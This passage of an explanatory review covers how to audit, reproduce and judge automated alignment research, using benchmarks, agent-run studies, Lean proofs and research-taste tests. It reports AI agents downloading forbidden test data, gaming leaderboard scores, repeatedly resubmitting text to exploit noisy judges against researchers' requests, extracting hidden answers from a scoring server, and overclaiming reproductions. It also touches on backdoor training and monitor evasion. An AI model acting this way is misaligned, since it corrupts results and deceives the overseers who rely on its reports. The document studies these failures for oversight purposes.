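Queen and colleagues summarise this as finding 14 times as many valid errors. The four reviewers without the audit agent found only one planted error between them, so one more would have halved the ratio to seven. The gap is still wide enough that the audit agent probably helped.

On average, a reviewer with the audit agent still found only about a tenth of the planted errors. Even if no two of these reviewers found the same error, the group found at most 14 of the 36. These rates would probably have been higher if the paper had also contained easy errors, and lower if it had contained the nearly impossible ones.

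The experiment also can't separate the benefit of the detailed records from the benefit of any AI help, because the comparison group had neither. A better comparison would give every reviewer an ordinary coding agent and only half of them the checkpoints.

In the group with the audit agent, 19 of the 33 reported problems did not match a planted error. Some were probably false alarms, while others may have been real mistakes in the original AI-written paper. The reviewers did not simply accept the agent's findings. When it reported a numerical inconsistency, one reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper that supported the numbers, and the agent withdrew the objection.

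The audit agent also found a serious problem that nobody had planted. It traced some stored predictions to test data that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded despite instructions to avoid it, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers returned to an earlier checkpoint, tightened the restrictions and reran the later rounds. They could keep the work done before the violation because the records preserved the order of events.

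### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Unlike a reviewer of a finished paper, who knows which claims to check, a researcher who oversees a group of agents first has to work out what they have been doing. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three research tasks that its alignment team gave to groups of four to six Claude agents. A run typically lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. A leaderboard ranked the submissions by a held-out score, and the agents could read each other's work.

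The team's best tool for analysing a run is the "check-in". The team copies an agent's conversation partway through the run and asks the copy what its goal is and whether it would behave differently if there were no competition. A judge model then rates from 0 to 100 how well the agent's stated goal and actual behaviour match what the researcher wanted.

In the first task, the agents had to teach a model bundles of concepts, such as the colour red, a dog and a triangle, so that it could fill in the rest when given some of them. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The check-ins showed that this report was too favourable. One agent had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor, and another had started to optimise directly for the held-out score. A third had decided that this score was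 mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions. Its copy said that the agent would have stopped much earlier without the competition. These episodes did not spoil the run overall, but the researcher had missed that an agent was gaming the score.

In the second task, the agents tried to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) that would survive further training. Their methods reached the maximum score almost immediately. Since they could no longer improve their leaderboard score, they designed harder tests of their own and eventually found a method that worked. Arcadia Impact considers this by far its most successful run, and suspects that it went well because the agents had no score to improve. A single task can't establish that, although the agents behaved in much the same way when the team repeated the run with one fewer agent.

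Even this run was hard to verify, because the agents' descriptions gradually turned into private jargon. In one title from late in the run, an experiment "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". A reader who hasn't followed the run has to work out what "keying" and "meta" refer to before checking the claim. The August study requires each description to contain everything a reader needs to repeat the run, which should make this easier as long as the monitor that enforces the rule doesn't accept the same jargon.

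The third task was the most open-ended. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading through the AI safety community, and AI judges scored the post. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents had noticed that the judges gave the same text different scores, 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they kept resubmitting it in the hope of a high score.

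The researchers tried to stop this by asking for new ideas, changing how the score was calculated, and supplying a human-written draft to build on. Each time, the agents soon went back to resubmitting. They seem to have prioritised their original instruction to maximise the score over the later requests. Arcadia Impact also suggests that telling the agents which conclusion to argue for may have led them to think misrepresentation was acceptable.

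When the team repeated this task with Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, the agents again resubmitted, and the researcher dismissed the whole run. This time the researcher's impression was too negative. After a restart cleared its context, one agent stopped resubmitting and analysed data from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, though it went back to trying to raise its score as soon as it lost first place. Other agents spent a while testing their claims with outside AI models.

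### Reading a run without finding what one expects

Arcadia Impact thinks researchers who already have an opinion of a run will ask an AI system to search the logs for whatever they expect to find. They could guard against this by writing down their questions before the run and reading some submissions at random. If 10 of 200 submissions game the score, a random sample of 20 has about a two in three chance of including at least one. A random sample would also turn up good work in a run that looks like a failure.

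Check-ins help decide where to look, but they are weak evidence on their own. The copy may lie, as Arcadia Impact acknowledges. Asking whether it would behave differently without a competition also hints that the competition is a problem, and the copy may agree because of that hint. The answers are more convincing when the submissions confirm them, as the string of near-duplicates did in the first run.

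The two studies show how much cheating rates depend on the set-up. In the August study, only 1.6% of Opus 4.8's methods were resubmissions of this kind, but the same model resubmitted constantly in Arcadia Impact's third task. Chen and colleagues started every attempt in a fresh session and required a new description and approval for each method, which may have kept the rate low. Their scores may also have been less noisy than those AI judges give an essay. A developer who moves an agent to a new task can't assume that it will cheat as rarely as it did on the old one.

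### What an audit cannot settle

An auditor may share the author's blind spots. In the August study, Opus 4.8 designed the methods, checked the code against the rules and confirmed the suspected cheating. If two monitors each miss 20% of errors, together they will miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if their blind spots are identical. An auditor's mistakes should be more independent if it comes from a different developer, as in the DiscoveryAgent benchmark, but models trained on similar text may still share misconceptions.

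An agent's written reasoning may not show what drove its work. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. This matters most for cheating that depends on intent. Comparing two files is enough to detect an unchanged resubmission, but the agent's reasoning may be the only clear evidence of whether it meant to mislead a reviewer.

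A conclusion can also be wrong even if the paper, code and logs all agree. In one genetics project, DiscoveryAgent had to identify families of related genes, and grouped them by the first letters of their names. It therefore treated all genes whose names begin with "CD" as one family, which makes no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion. An audit agent found this error, but comparing the report with the code would not have been enough, because the code did what DiscoveryAgent intended. Queen and colleagues caution that their benchmark measures how well auditors find errors in research records, not whether the science is correct. Likewise, an audit can confirm how often a model deceived users in a set of tests, but not that the tests resemble real use.

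## Repeating experiments and checking proofs by machine

An audit compares a paper with the records of one experiment, so it can't show whether repeating the experiment would give the same result. People seldom check, because repeating work is slow. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, mention a project whose human teams took an average of 13 active days to reproduce an article and check its robustness, even with the original data and code. If agents can do this quickly, readers won't have to guess as often which results would hold up.

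### What each kind of repetition can expose

Take again the paper which reports that a training method halves a model's rate of deceptive answers. An agent could repeat the work in four ways:

| Step | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the authors' code | Numbers the code doesn't produce, missing files | Bugs in the code |
| Rebuild the method from the text alone | Bugs in the original code, steps the paper leaves out | Faulty data that both versions use |
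| Vary the analysis | A conclusion that depends on one choice, such as what counts as deceptive | Faults in the data behind every analysis |
| Change the seed, model or dataset | Luck, or an effect specific to one set-up | A measure that misses the deception that matters |

Even the first step, rerunning the original code on the same raw data, reveals many problems. Gao and Xiao cite a study that did this for 168 finance research teams and got exactly the original results only 52% of the time.

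### How often agents succeed

Agents have become very good at rerunning code that works. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that on a corrected version of CORE-Bench, a benchmark for this task, the best agent scored 100% and the next four each scored 97.4%. But *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that the benchmark draws on a platform where most projects already run.

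Ordinary papers are much harder to reproduce. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the researchers chose in advance one central result to reproduce, how close the agent had to get, and a budget of GPU time. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that had released code, data and the trained model. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when it also had to write the code.

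An average attempt cost $12.21, about 1% of what FARS spent on writing a paper. Each confirmed reproduction cost $66. These costs apply only to modest experiments, because the benchmark excluded any that needed more than 96 hours on one high-end GPU.

Failed attempts used only 29% of their GPU budget on average, so most agents stopped for reasons other than a lack of computing time. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. The agents also judged their own success poorly. They claimed 128 reproductions, but an auditor running on Claude Sonnet 5 confirmed only 73 from the logs and outputs. The auditor confirmed 10 for one agent that claimed 43, and 27 for the strongest agent, which had claimed only 19.

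Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so the best current agents would probably do better. But when Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested ten frontier agent configurations on 93 tasks from 12 research areas in *PAPERBENCHX*, the best fully reproduced only 13 (14%), though it scored 59% with partial credit. Together, the ten fully reproduced 22, so it can help to try several agents. Training may also help, since a fairly small model that Hughes and his coauthors trained on replication tasks did better on new ones than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

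The largest attempt so far was a 19-day public challenge to reproduce papers from ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. An automated judge considered 266 papers fully reproduced and found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, so one agent's verdict is not enough to establish whether a paper reproduces.

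### What a failed attempt is worth

A confirmed reproduction is good evidence that the reported number is real, because an agent is unlikely to arrive at the same number by accident. A failure is much weaker evidence that the paper can't be reproduced. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort, published by Raff in 2019, that reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers (64%) without the authors' code. If 64% of papers can be reproduced from their text and an agent reproduces 15% of all papers, it fails on about three quarters of the reproducible ones. A failure therefore multiplies the odds that a paper can't be reproduced by only 1.3. Five failures by different agents would multiply those odds by nearly 4 if they were independent, but one vague paragraph in the paper could cause all five.

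Random variation also causes some failures. In 76 attempts, the agent followed the paper's method faithfully and still missed the target, and Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of these misses come from the agent's mistakes and how many from differences in seeds and hardware. If the published score and the agent's score each vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, a correct rerun will fall more than a point short of the published score 24% of the time. Averaging five reruns lowers this only to 18%, because the published score is still a single noisy measurement.

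### Finding new data

Replication in the strict sense needs new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with the Center for Open Science, tested agents on 39 claims that people had already tried to replicate in the SCORE project. Given the new data and the replicators' code, GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the humans on 30 claims (77%). It did much worse at finding data, locating everything it needed for only three of the 19 studies whose replication data were on the web. GPT-5 came out in 2025, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

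The Center for Open Science also plans to test language models on reproducibility and robustness, and to compare them with expert teams on some of the same papers. It does not seem to have published those comparisons yet.

Getting new data should be less of an obstacle in alignment research, where an agent can often write new test questions or download another open model. It is harder to make sure that the new questions measure the same thing as the old ones and are no easier.

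### 324 finance papers, analysed 62,409 ways

Varying the analysis used to be the most tedious step, since each paper allows hundreds of reasonable variations. Gao and Xiao had agents vary the analyses of 324 finance papers in a multiverse analysis, which repeats a study under every combination of defensible choices. Each paper relies on one of 13 natural experiments, events such as a new regulation that affect some firms and not others. In one, the US securities regulator lifted certain limits on short selling for every third stock in an index.

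The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. For each paper, they went through four steps:

1. One agent rebuilt the data, if the authors had not shared it, and another tried to reproduce the paper's main estimate.
2. An agent listed every choice that could affect the estimate. The median paper had 26 choices with 215 options between them.
3. An auditor agent rejected invalid options, picked the four to eight most important choices, and combined the remaining options in every possible way. The median paper ended up with 192 versions of the analysis.
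4. Another agent ran all the versions, and a separate one checked its code.

The auditor fixed the versions and the method for calculating p-values before any agent saw an alternative result. No agent could read published criticism of the paper it was working on.

A version supported the claim if its estimate had the same sign as the published one and a two-sided p-value below 0.10. The main measure was therefore

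share supported = versions with the published sign and p < 0.10 / all versions that ran

leaving out versions that changed what the estimate meant. Across 304 claims of a positive or negative effect, the average share was 25% and the median 15%. For 23% of the claims, no version supported the published result. If there were no effect at all, about 5% of versions would pass by chance, and the 16 papers that reported no effect averaged 7%. Most published claims did better than that, but not by much. Estimates kept the published sign in 68% of versions on average, so lost significance was a more common problem than a reversed effect.

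Some of this weakness comes from the agents' reconstruction of the data. They reproduced the main estimate for 42% of the claims. The rate was 83% when they found the authors' data or code and 39% when they didn't. When they failed, their number of observations usually differed from the published number by more than 1%. The average share supported was 41% for the claims they reproduced and 14% for the others, so 41% is a fairer measure of how robust the claims are.

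Even reproduced claims had less support as the analysis departed further from the original. When the agents could identify the original analysis, it supported the claim 81% of the time. Support fell to 64% with one choice changed and 47% with three or more changed. For 16% of all claims, a single choice largely decided the result. One paper studied a law that states adopted at different dates, and the auditor accepted three statistical methods for such data. The paper's claim held in 100% of the analyses that used one method, 81% of those that used another and 2% of those that used the third.

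Gao and Xiao also looked for features that were associated with a higher share supported. The table compares papers on the same natural experiment, one feature at a time.

| Feature of the claim | Difference in share supported | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Published t-statistic twice as large | +14 points | < 0.001 |
| Authors' data or code found | +20 points | 0.014 |
| Outcome that the event affects directly | +35 points | 0.063 |
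| Top journal, compared with journals outside two standard rankings | +8 points | 0.054 |
| Ten more earlier papers on the same event | −1.6 points | 0.14 |

The t-statistic is much like the z-statistic behind a p-value, so this agrees with the evidence that p-values predict replication. The result for direct outcomes comes from only eight papers. Controlling for the other features almost eliminates the advantage of top journals.

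Gao and Xiao caution that a low share doesn't show a claim is false, because some defensible versions add noise and can hide a true effect. They ran the pipeline only once per paper, with one auditor, and another auditor might have chosen different versions.

The same method would suit many alignment experiments and could be cheaper there. If a developer has saved a model's answers, an agent can rescore them with different definitions of deception, different judge models and different rules for excluding unclear cases, without retraining anything. In the finance papers, the definition of the outcome was most often the choice that mattered most, and "deceptive" probably leaves more room for interpretation than most financial outcomes. The agent that wrote the paper shouldn't choose which versions of the analysis to run, since it could pick ones already known to pass.

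### What Lean checks

A computer can check the proof of a mathematical claim, so good writing doesn't help an invalid proof pass. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so that a program can verify every step. Its creator explains in *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) that only a small core of the software has to be trusted, and that other programs can check the same proof independently.

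On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took on average roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

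According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn ones did not. A sign error in a proof is the sort of mistake Lean catches. Still, the withdrawals provide almost no evidence of how much safer the checked papers are, because all three trace back to a single error, and a randomly placed error would have had about a 55% chance of landing in a paper without code.

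Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement written in the code, so somebody has to confirm that this statement matches the one in the paper. Xena, a blog about using Lean in mathematics, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles. It is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean could not accept a proof of it, so the error would be noticed. A statement that is true but weaker than the one in the paper is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof.

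Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code always includes the main theorem, but a reader who sees only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume it does. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper.

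Reading the formal statement can take a lot of work. One statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on over 10,000 lines of definitions outside Lean's standard library. The reader also has to run the check and look for shortcuts. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof pass the check, along with everything built on it.

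### Which alignment claims could be proved

Some alignment theory is already mathematical and could be formalized in Lean. One example is debate, where two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Theorists have proved that, if both sides argue perfectly, the judge can settle questions far too hard for it to answer alone. Lean could confirm that this result follows from its assumptions, but not that real models argue perfectly or that human judges behave like the judge in the theorem. Lean would even accept a valid proof whose assumptions no system satisfies, although the theorem would then not apply to any system.

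Proofs can also cover the software around an experiment. De Moura describes how an AI system translated zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Developers could do the same for a scoring program or a sandbox if they can state precisely what it must never do, but that statement is easy to get wrong. In the weak-to-strong study, agents worked out hidden answers from the scores that the server returned, so even a valid proof that the server never sends out the answers would not have stopped them.

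Claims about trained models are the hardest to state in a form that Lean can check. TorchLean, which Lean's website lists among the releases of May 2026, connects Lean to PyTorch, the software in which researchers build many neural networks. Such tools might let someone prove that a small network's output stays within certain limits for a given range of inputs. But "This model does not deceive its users" has no agreed formal definition, so Lean cannot check it yet. The same is true of most of the alignment results in the earlier sections, which are measurements of how models behaved. For those, an agent can at best repeat the experiment.

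## Judging ideas and arguments that no experiment settles

Researchers have to decide which experiments deserve time and money before there are any results to check. Other alignment work, such as an argument about how a future model might behave, may never lead to an experiment that settles it in time. Researchers often call the ability to choose good research directions "taste". AI agents will need taste, or a substitute for it, to direct their own research.

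### A benchmark for research taste

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. It started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, in which fellows spend four months on a safety project. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, such as why defences that do well on a benchmark still fail against new attacks. The model then wrote new proposals to answer 45 such questions. Several rounds of filtering left three proposals for each question, or 135 in total.

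Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of a full-time alignment researcher). Four of them read each set of three proposals and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, much as repliCATS groups do.

Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher clearly preferred one. A pair qualified if the same researcher, after the discussion, was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs. For each pair, a model had to predict which proposal the researcher preferred.

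The team estimated how well people would do by comparing these preferences with scores from researchers who had read the same proposals but had not discussed them with the first researcher. These held-out researchers agreed with the first researcher's preferences 77% of the time. Often none of them had scored both proposals, so the comparison combined scores from different people. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where one held-out researcher had scored both.

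The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, got 60%, and most were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even Fable 5's score could be mostly luck. With 92 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard error of 5.2 points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would get about 60% on average. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of skill. The newest model in the test came out in July 2026, so current ones may do better.

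### Order, directness and novelty

Many models changed their answers when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals. The swap changed the probability Qwen3.7-Max assigned to a proposal by an average of 25 percentage points, though asking again in the same order also changed it by 16. Fable 5's changed by only 4 points in either case. The scores above are averaged over both orders, but models that were more sensitive to order still tended to do worse. Anyone who asks a model to compare two ideas can check for this fault by asking twice, once in each order.

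The models also put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the motivating question. Like the researchers, they were told that every proposal answered its question well enough and that they should judge the content instead. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications were based on that question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the same-question pairs from about 29% to 47%. There are only 18 such pairs, so each model gained about three, which left them about as accurate as guessing.

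The researchers sometimes counted it against a proposal that it answered the prompt directly. In one discussion, a researcher defended an idea as a simple first step, while her partner disliked it because it was "just executing the prompt".

Baig and colleagues also asked the five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' preferences closely followed their own views on importance, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.83, but those views had a correlation of at most 0.23 with the researchers' preferences. The models' views on novelty correlated better with the researchers' preferences, at 0.36 to 0.51, but had little connection with the models' own preferences. A developer could probably raise a model's score by telling it to favour novel ideas, but this would improve its research only if the researchers are right to prefer such ideas.

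### How often the researchers agreed

The table shows how often the researchers agreed with held-out colleagues about proposals for the same question.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

At first, the researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance. Across all judgements, discussion did not increase agreement with outsiders. Baig and colleagues emphasise a rise from 53% to 68%, which compares all judgements before the discussion with only the strongly confident ones after it. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement rose by nine points, but this could be chance, with only 60 or 70 comparisons on each side. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so discussion may have added something that averaging does not, but the evidence is weak.

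Fable 5 sorted 129 recorded disagreements between researchers by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Researchers can clear up a misreading by talking, but they need an experiment to settle whether a technique will generalise. No experiment can establish how much novelty should count.

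The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, plus an hour to discuss them. A commenter on the online announcement of *TASTE* doubted that this gave either the people or the models enough resources to form a considered opinion.

An informal trial supports this concern. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals, picked from 40, in the first round of selection for the Fellows Program. None of the people who ranked them realized that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Baig and colleagues take this partly as a sign that models can write good proposals and partly as a limitation of quick review. In a separate comparison, human and model-written proposals each won about half the time. Random choices would have produced the same tie, and the judges agreed with one another only about half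 the time.

### Whether agreement means the experts are right

TASTE's 92 pairs are about 1% of the 9,045 that 135 proposals can form. Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 preferences, and one of them supplied 38. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model predicts a few people's strongest preferences. A model that can't predict these is unlikely to predict weaker ones. But a high score would not show that a model can choose between two proposals of similar quality, which research managers often have to do.

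A model with good taste could also lose points, because for 16 of the pairs, most of the held-out scores favoured the proposal that the benchmark counts as worse. The estimate of human performance depends on a few proposals that appear many times. Without the four most frequent ones, human agreement falls to about 70% while Fable 5 gets 62%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8.

A simple model shows what agreement can reveal about accuracy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability a. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

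agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If experienced researchers agree with each other 77% of the time, each could be right 87% of the time. But each could also be right only 13% of the time, because people who are usually wrong can agree just as often as people who are usually right. It seems unlikely that experienced researchers do that much worse than chance, but their agreement alone can't rule it out.

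The researchers' errors are probably not independent either. All ten came through two organisations in the same field, and they have probably read many of the same papers. If people in the field wrongly believe that some technique will generalise, the ten researchers will agree about proposals that depend on it and all be mistaken.

Somebody would have to carry out the proposals to find out who was right. The Fellows Program allows $15,000 a month for computing, so four-month projects on all 50 proposals in the benchmark could cost $3 million in computing alone. People would still have to decide which results mattered more. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) avoids this expense by ranking papers by how fast they gain citations. That measures influence on other researchers, and citations are a poor guide to whether a finding will replicate.

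### Arguments are easier to judge than conclusions

Some questions can't be settled by any experiment. For these, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that we judge individual arguments instead of final answers. People who disagree about a moral theory can often agree that a particular objection to it is strong, especially if they can see which points the theory's defenders have already addressed.

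One of their examples concerns whether a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Both look like plain facts, but together they imply that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, since what somebody believes is a matter of fact, whatever the belief is about. According to another critique, the moral claim is hidden in the premise that all her beliefs are true, because this implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. That critique got 0.95, 1 and 1. A reader can see that the second critique is better without knowing whether moral conclusions ever follow from facts, but Claude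 Opus 4 rated the first as fully correct.

The raters also score each critique on narrower questions, such as whether its claims are true and how central the point it attacks is. When their overall scores differ widely, they discuss why, and can add a revised rating if one of them overlooked something.

Newer models do much better at this. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined an expanded set of 1,461 arguments with two other tests in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. On their scale, 0 is random guessing and about 91 is the best score they think possible, given the noise in human ratings. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6, and got 51% on TASTE. The scales differ, but the contrast makes sense, because a flaw in an argument is usually in the text itself, while the value of a research project depends on facts that nobody knows yet.

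Another test checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, which evaluators can do without knowing the correct answers. Suppose a model puts the chance that its successor will scheme at 30%, and the chance that it will scheme and evade its monitors at 40%. These estimates can't both be right, because the second event can't happen without the first. Inconsistent answers are a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning on a topic, but consistent ones can still be wrong.

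The argument ratings have some of the same weaknesses as TASTE. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, so the score largely measures agreement with one expert. The 2025 paper also warns that model-written critiques tend to be weak, while long critiques by the research team are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising the writing style. Someone who can identify the strong objections to a safety case still has to decide how likely the AI system is to be safe.

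### Carlsmith's plan to start with experiments

Carlsmith calls research conceptual when people mostly have to evaluate it by thinking and arguing, rather than by running experiments or checking mathematics. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it does not count, because experiments could test its predictions and other physicists could check the mathematics. Carlsmith credits these two kinds of check for much of science's success. Philosophers and people who try to predict the distant future mostly have to work without them, and their disagreements tend to last. Work on how AI systems might become dangerous, or on an overall plan for making them safe, is often in the same position.

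Empirical alignment research is easier to check than conceptual work, partly because researchers can experiment on a model directly and at computer speed. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating empirical research first and using it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, AI agents could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people notice them. The agents could also ask models to forecast events that took place after the models' training data ends.

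Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system as good at alignment research as the best human experts without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. He compares this to building an AI system that does physics, which doesn't require the developers to do much physics. The August study by Chen and colleagues fits his ordering, because it automated work on failures that public benchmarks could already measure.

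TASTE complicates the plan, because all its proposals were for empirical research and the researchers still barely agreed at first. Choosing between two experiments that nobody has run is a conceptual task by Carlsmith's definition, since the choice comes before the data. A bad judgement about safety could do far more harm than a bad choice of experiment, which usually wastes only time and money. Carlsmith also accepts that a safety case for such a system is partly conceptual, because somebody has to turn varied evidence into an estimate of risk.

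### Training on easier tasks

Training an agent on human approval does not correct the mistakes that people miss, so Bowkis and colleagues discuss two alternatives. The simpler one is to train the agent on a related task that people can grade.

Suppose a developer wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Nobody can grade these designs with confidence, so the developer first trains the agent on a task anyone can grade, which is predicting the results of existing honesty tests. The developer checks the agent's predictions on tests it has not seen, then asks it to design a new experiment. The developer hopes that an agent that predicts well has learned what makes models honest or dishonest.

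Bowkis and colleagues object that the agent can learn only as much about honesty as the existing tests measure. If those tests catch outright lies but not misleading omissions, the agent could predict every result correctly and still design experiments that miss omissions. The developer could not measure this failure, because that would require grading the designs.

Carlsmith suggests studying how agents generalise across levels of difficulty. If people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an agent on level 1 and see how it does on level 2. Good results would be some evidence that it will also do well on level 3. But an agent that has learned physics and one that has learned to satisfy the graders may look the same on levels 1 and 2 and differ only on level 3.

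Some people expect that training on a wide enough range of checkable tasks will produce good judgement everywhere, and they cite how well models now write. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good at judging writing, so developers could train for it fairly directly. Models' success at writing therefore doesn't show that skills transfer to tasks that people judge badly.

### Splitting a judgement into parts

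The other remedy, scalable oversight, uses AI systems to help people judge work that they could not judge alone. Debate is one example.

Suppose two agents debate whether an experiment shows that a model is honest, and the case for honesty has 20 steps. The opposing agent attacks the step it thinks is weakest, claiming that the model recognised the test because every question began with the same sentence. The agent defending the case replies that the model gave the same answers when the researchers removed that sentence. The judge can look up those answers and settle the point without checking the other 19 steps. If the opposing agent is good at finding flaws and has a reason to expose them, this one manageable check gives the judge evidence about the whole case.

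This works less well if the disputed step is also a matter of judgement. The agents might disagree, as experts do, about how much an experiment on a model trained to scheme reveals about the next model a company plans to release. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting up a judgement is useful if people find each part easier than the whole, but consider it an open question whether this is true of alignment research. They add that debate has no good method for recombining parts whose uncertainties are correlated.

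Carlsmith also doubts that a large team of average crowd workers could evaluate new string theory research, even after listening to AI systems debate it. But he notes that the immediate goal is to judge research comparable to that of the best human experts, which should be much easier than judging superhuman work.

### Tests on finished research

Both remedies need testing on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that are hard for a beginner but easy for an expert. Beginners would judge the work with and without help from a debate, and comparing their judgments with the experts' answers would show whether the debate made the beginners more accurate.

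They also suggest testing agents on research that people finished after the agent's training cutoff. An agent could receive the notes, code and early results from halfway through a project and decide what to do next. Evaluators could then compare its progress with the original team's. In another test they propose, one team plants errors in a collection of papers and a second team tries to find them with help from agents.

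These tests fail if the model has seen the answer. In a comment on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, the user djr suggests giving the model a paper's title and authors and asking it to recall as much of the content as possible. Guesses from a model trained before the paper appeared would show how much anyone could infer from the title alone.

Also, if the agent recommends a different experiment from the one the team ran, the records of a finished project usually won't show whether the agent's choice would have worked better. And researchers can build such tests only from questions that somebody has settled, so good results may not carry over to unsettled ones.

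### Taste or many attempts

Wen and colleagues question whether agents need taste. In their weak-to-strong study, agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher. The study compared two teams of nine agents, one in which each agent started with a different vague direction and one with no assigned directions. The team with directions improved faster and reached a higher final score. The team without them soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers.

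They measured the variety of ideas by sorting them into 11 categories and calculating the entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of agents working in each category. Nine agents in nine categories give 3.2 bits. If seven of them work on self-training and the other two each try something else, the entropy falls to 1.0.

Judging ideas in advance did not work well in this study. Agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The agents did much worse with a list of specific ideas that Claude wrote beforehand than with vague directions, partly because many principled-sounding ideas did not work. Wen and colleagues suggest that correcting the teacher's labels with Bayes' rule, though elegant, might do worse than simple self-distillation. They conclude that it is debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity. The results support diversity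 only modestly, because each arrangement had a single team and agents could check their scores as often as they liked.

Taste is worth more when each attempt costs more. If 5% of ideas work, trying 50 gives a 92% chance of finding at least one that does. Someone whose taste doubles the success rate would need to try only 25 for about the same chance. The study cost about $22 per agent-hour, so if each idea took ten hours, trying 25 fewer would save about $5,500. The saving would be far larger if each attempt took two people four months.

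Trying many ideas also requires a reliable way to recognise the good ones. Suppose five of 100 ideas are good. A held-out test that passes 80% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones would select four good ideas and about five bad ones, few enough to examine closely. A judge who is right 60% of the time on both good and bad ideas (60% was Fable 5's accuracy on TASTE) would select three good ideas and 38 bad ones. Generating more ideas of the same quality would give the judge more selections without raising the small share that are good.

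## Combining many results into one safety judgement

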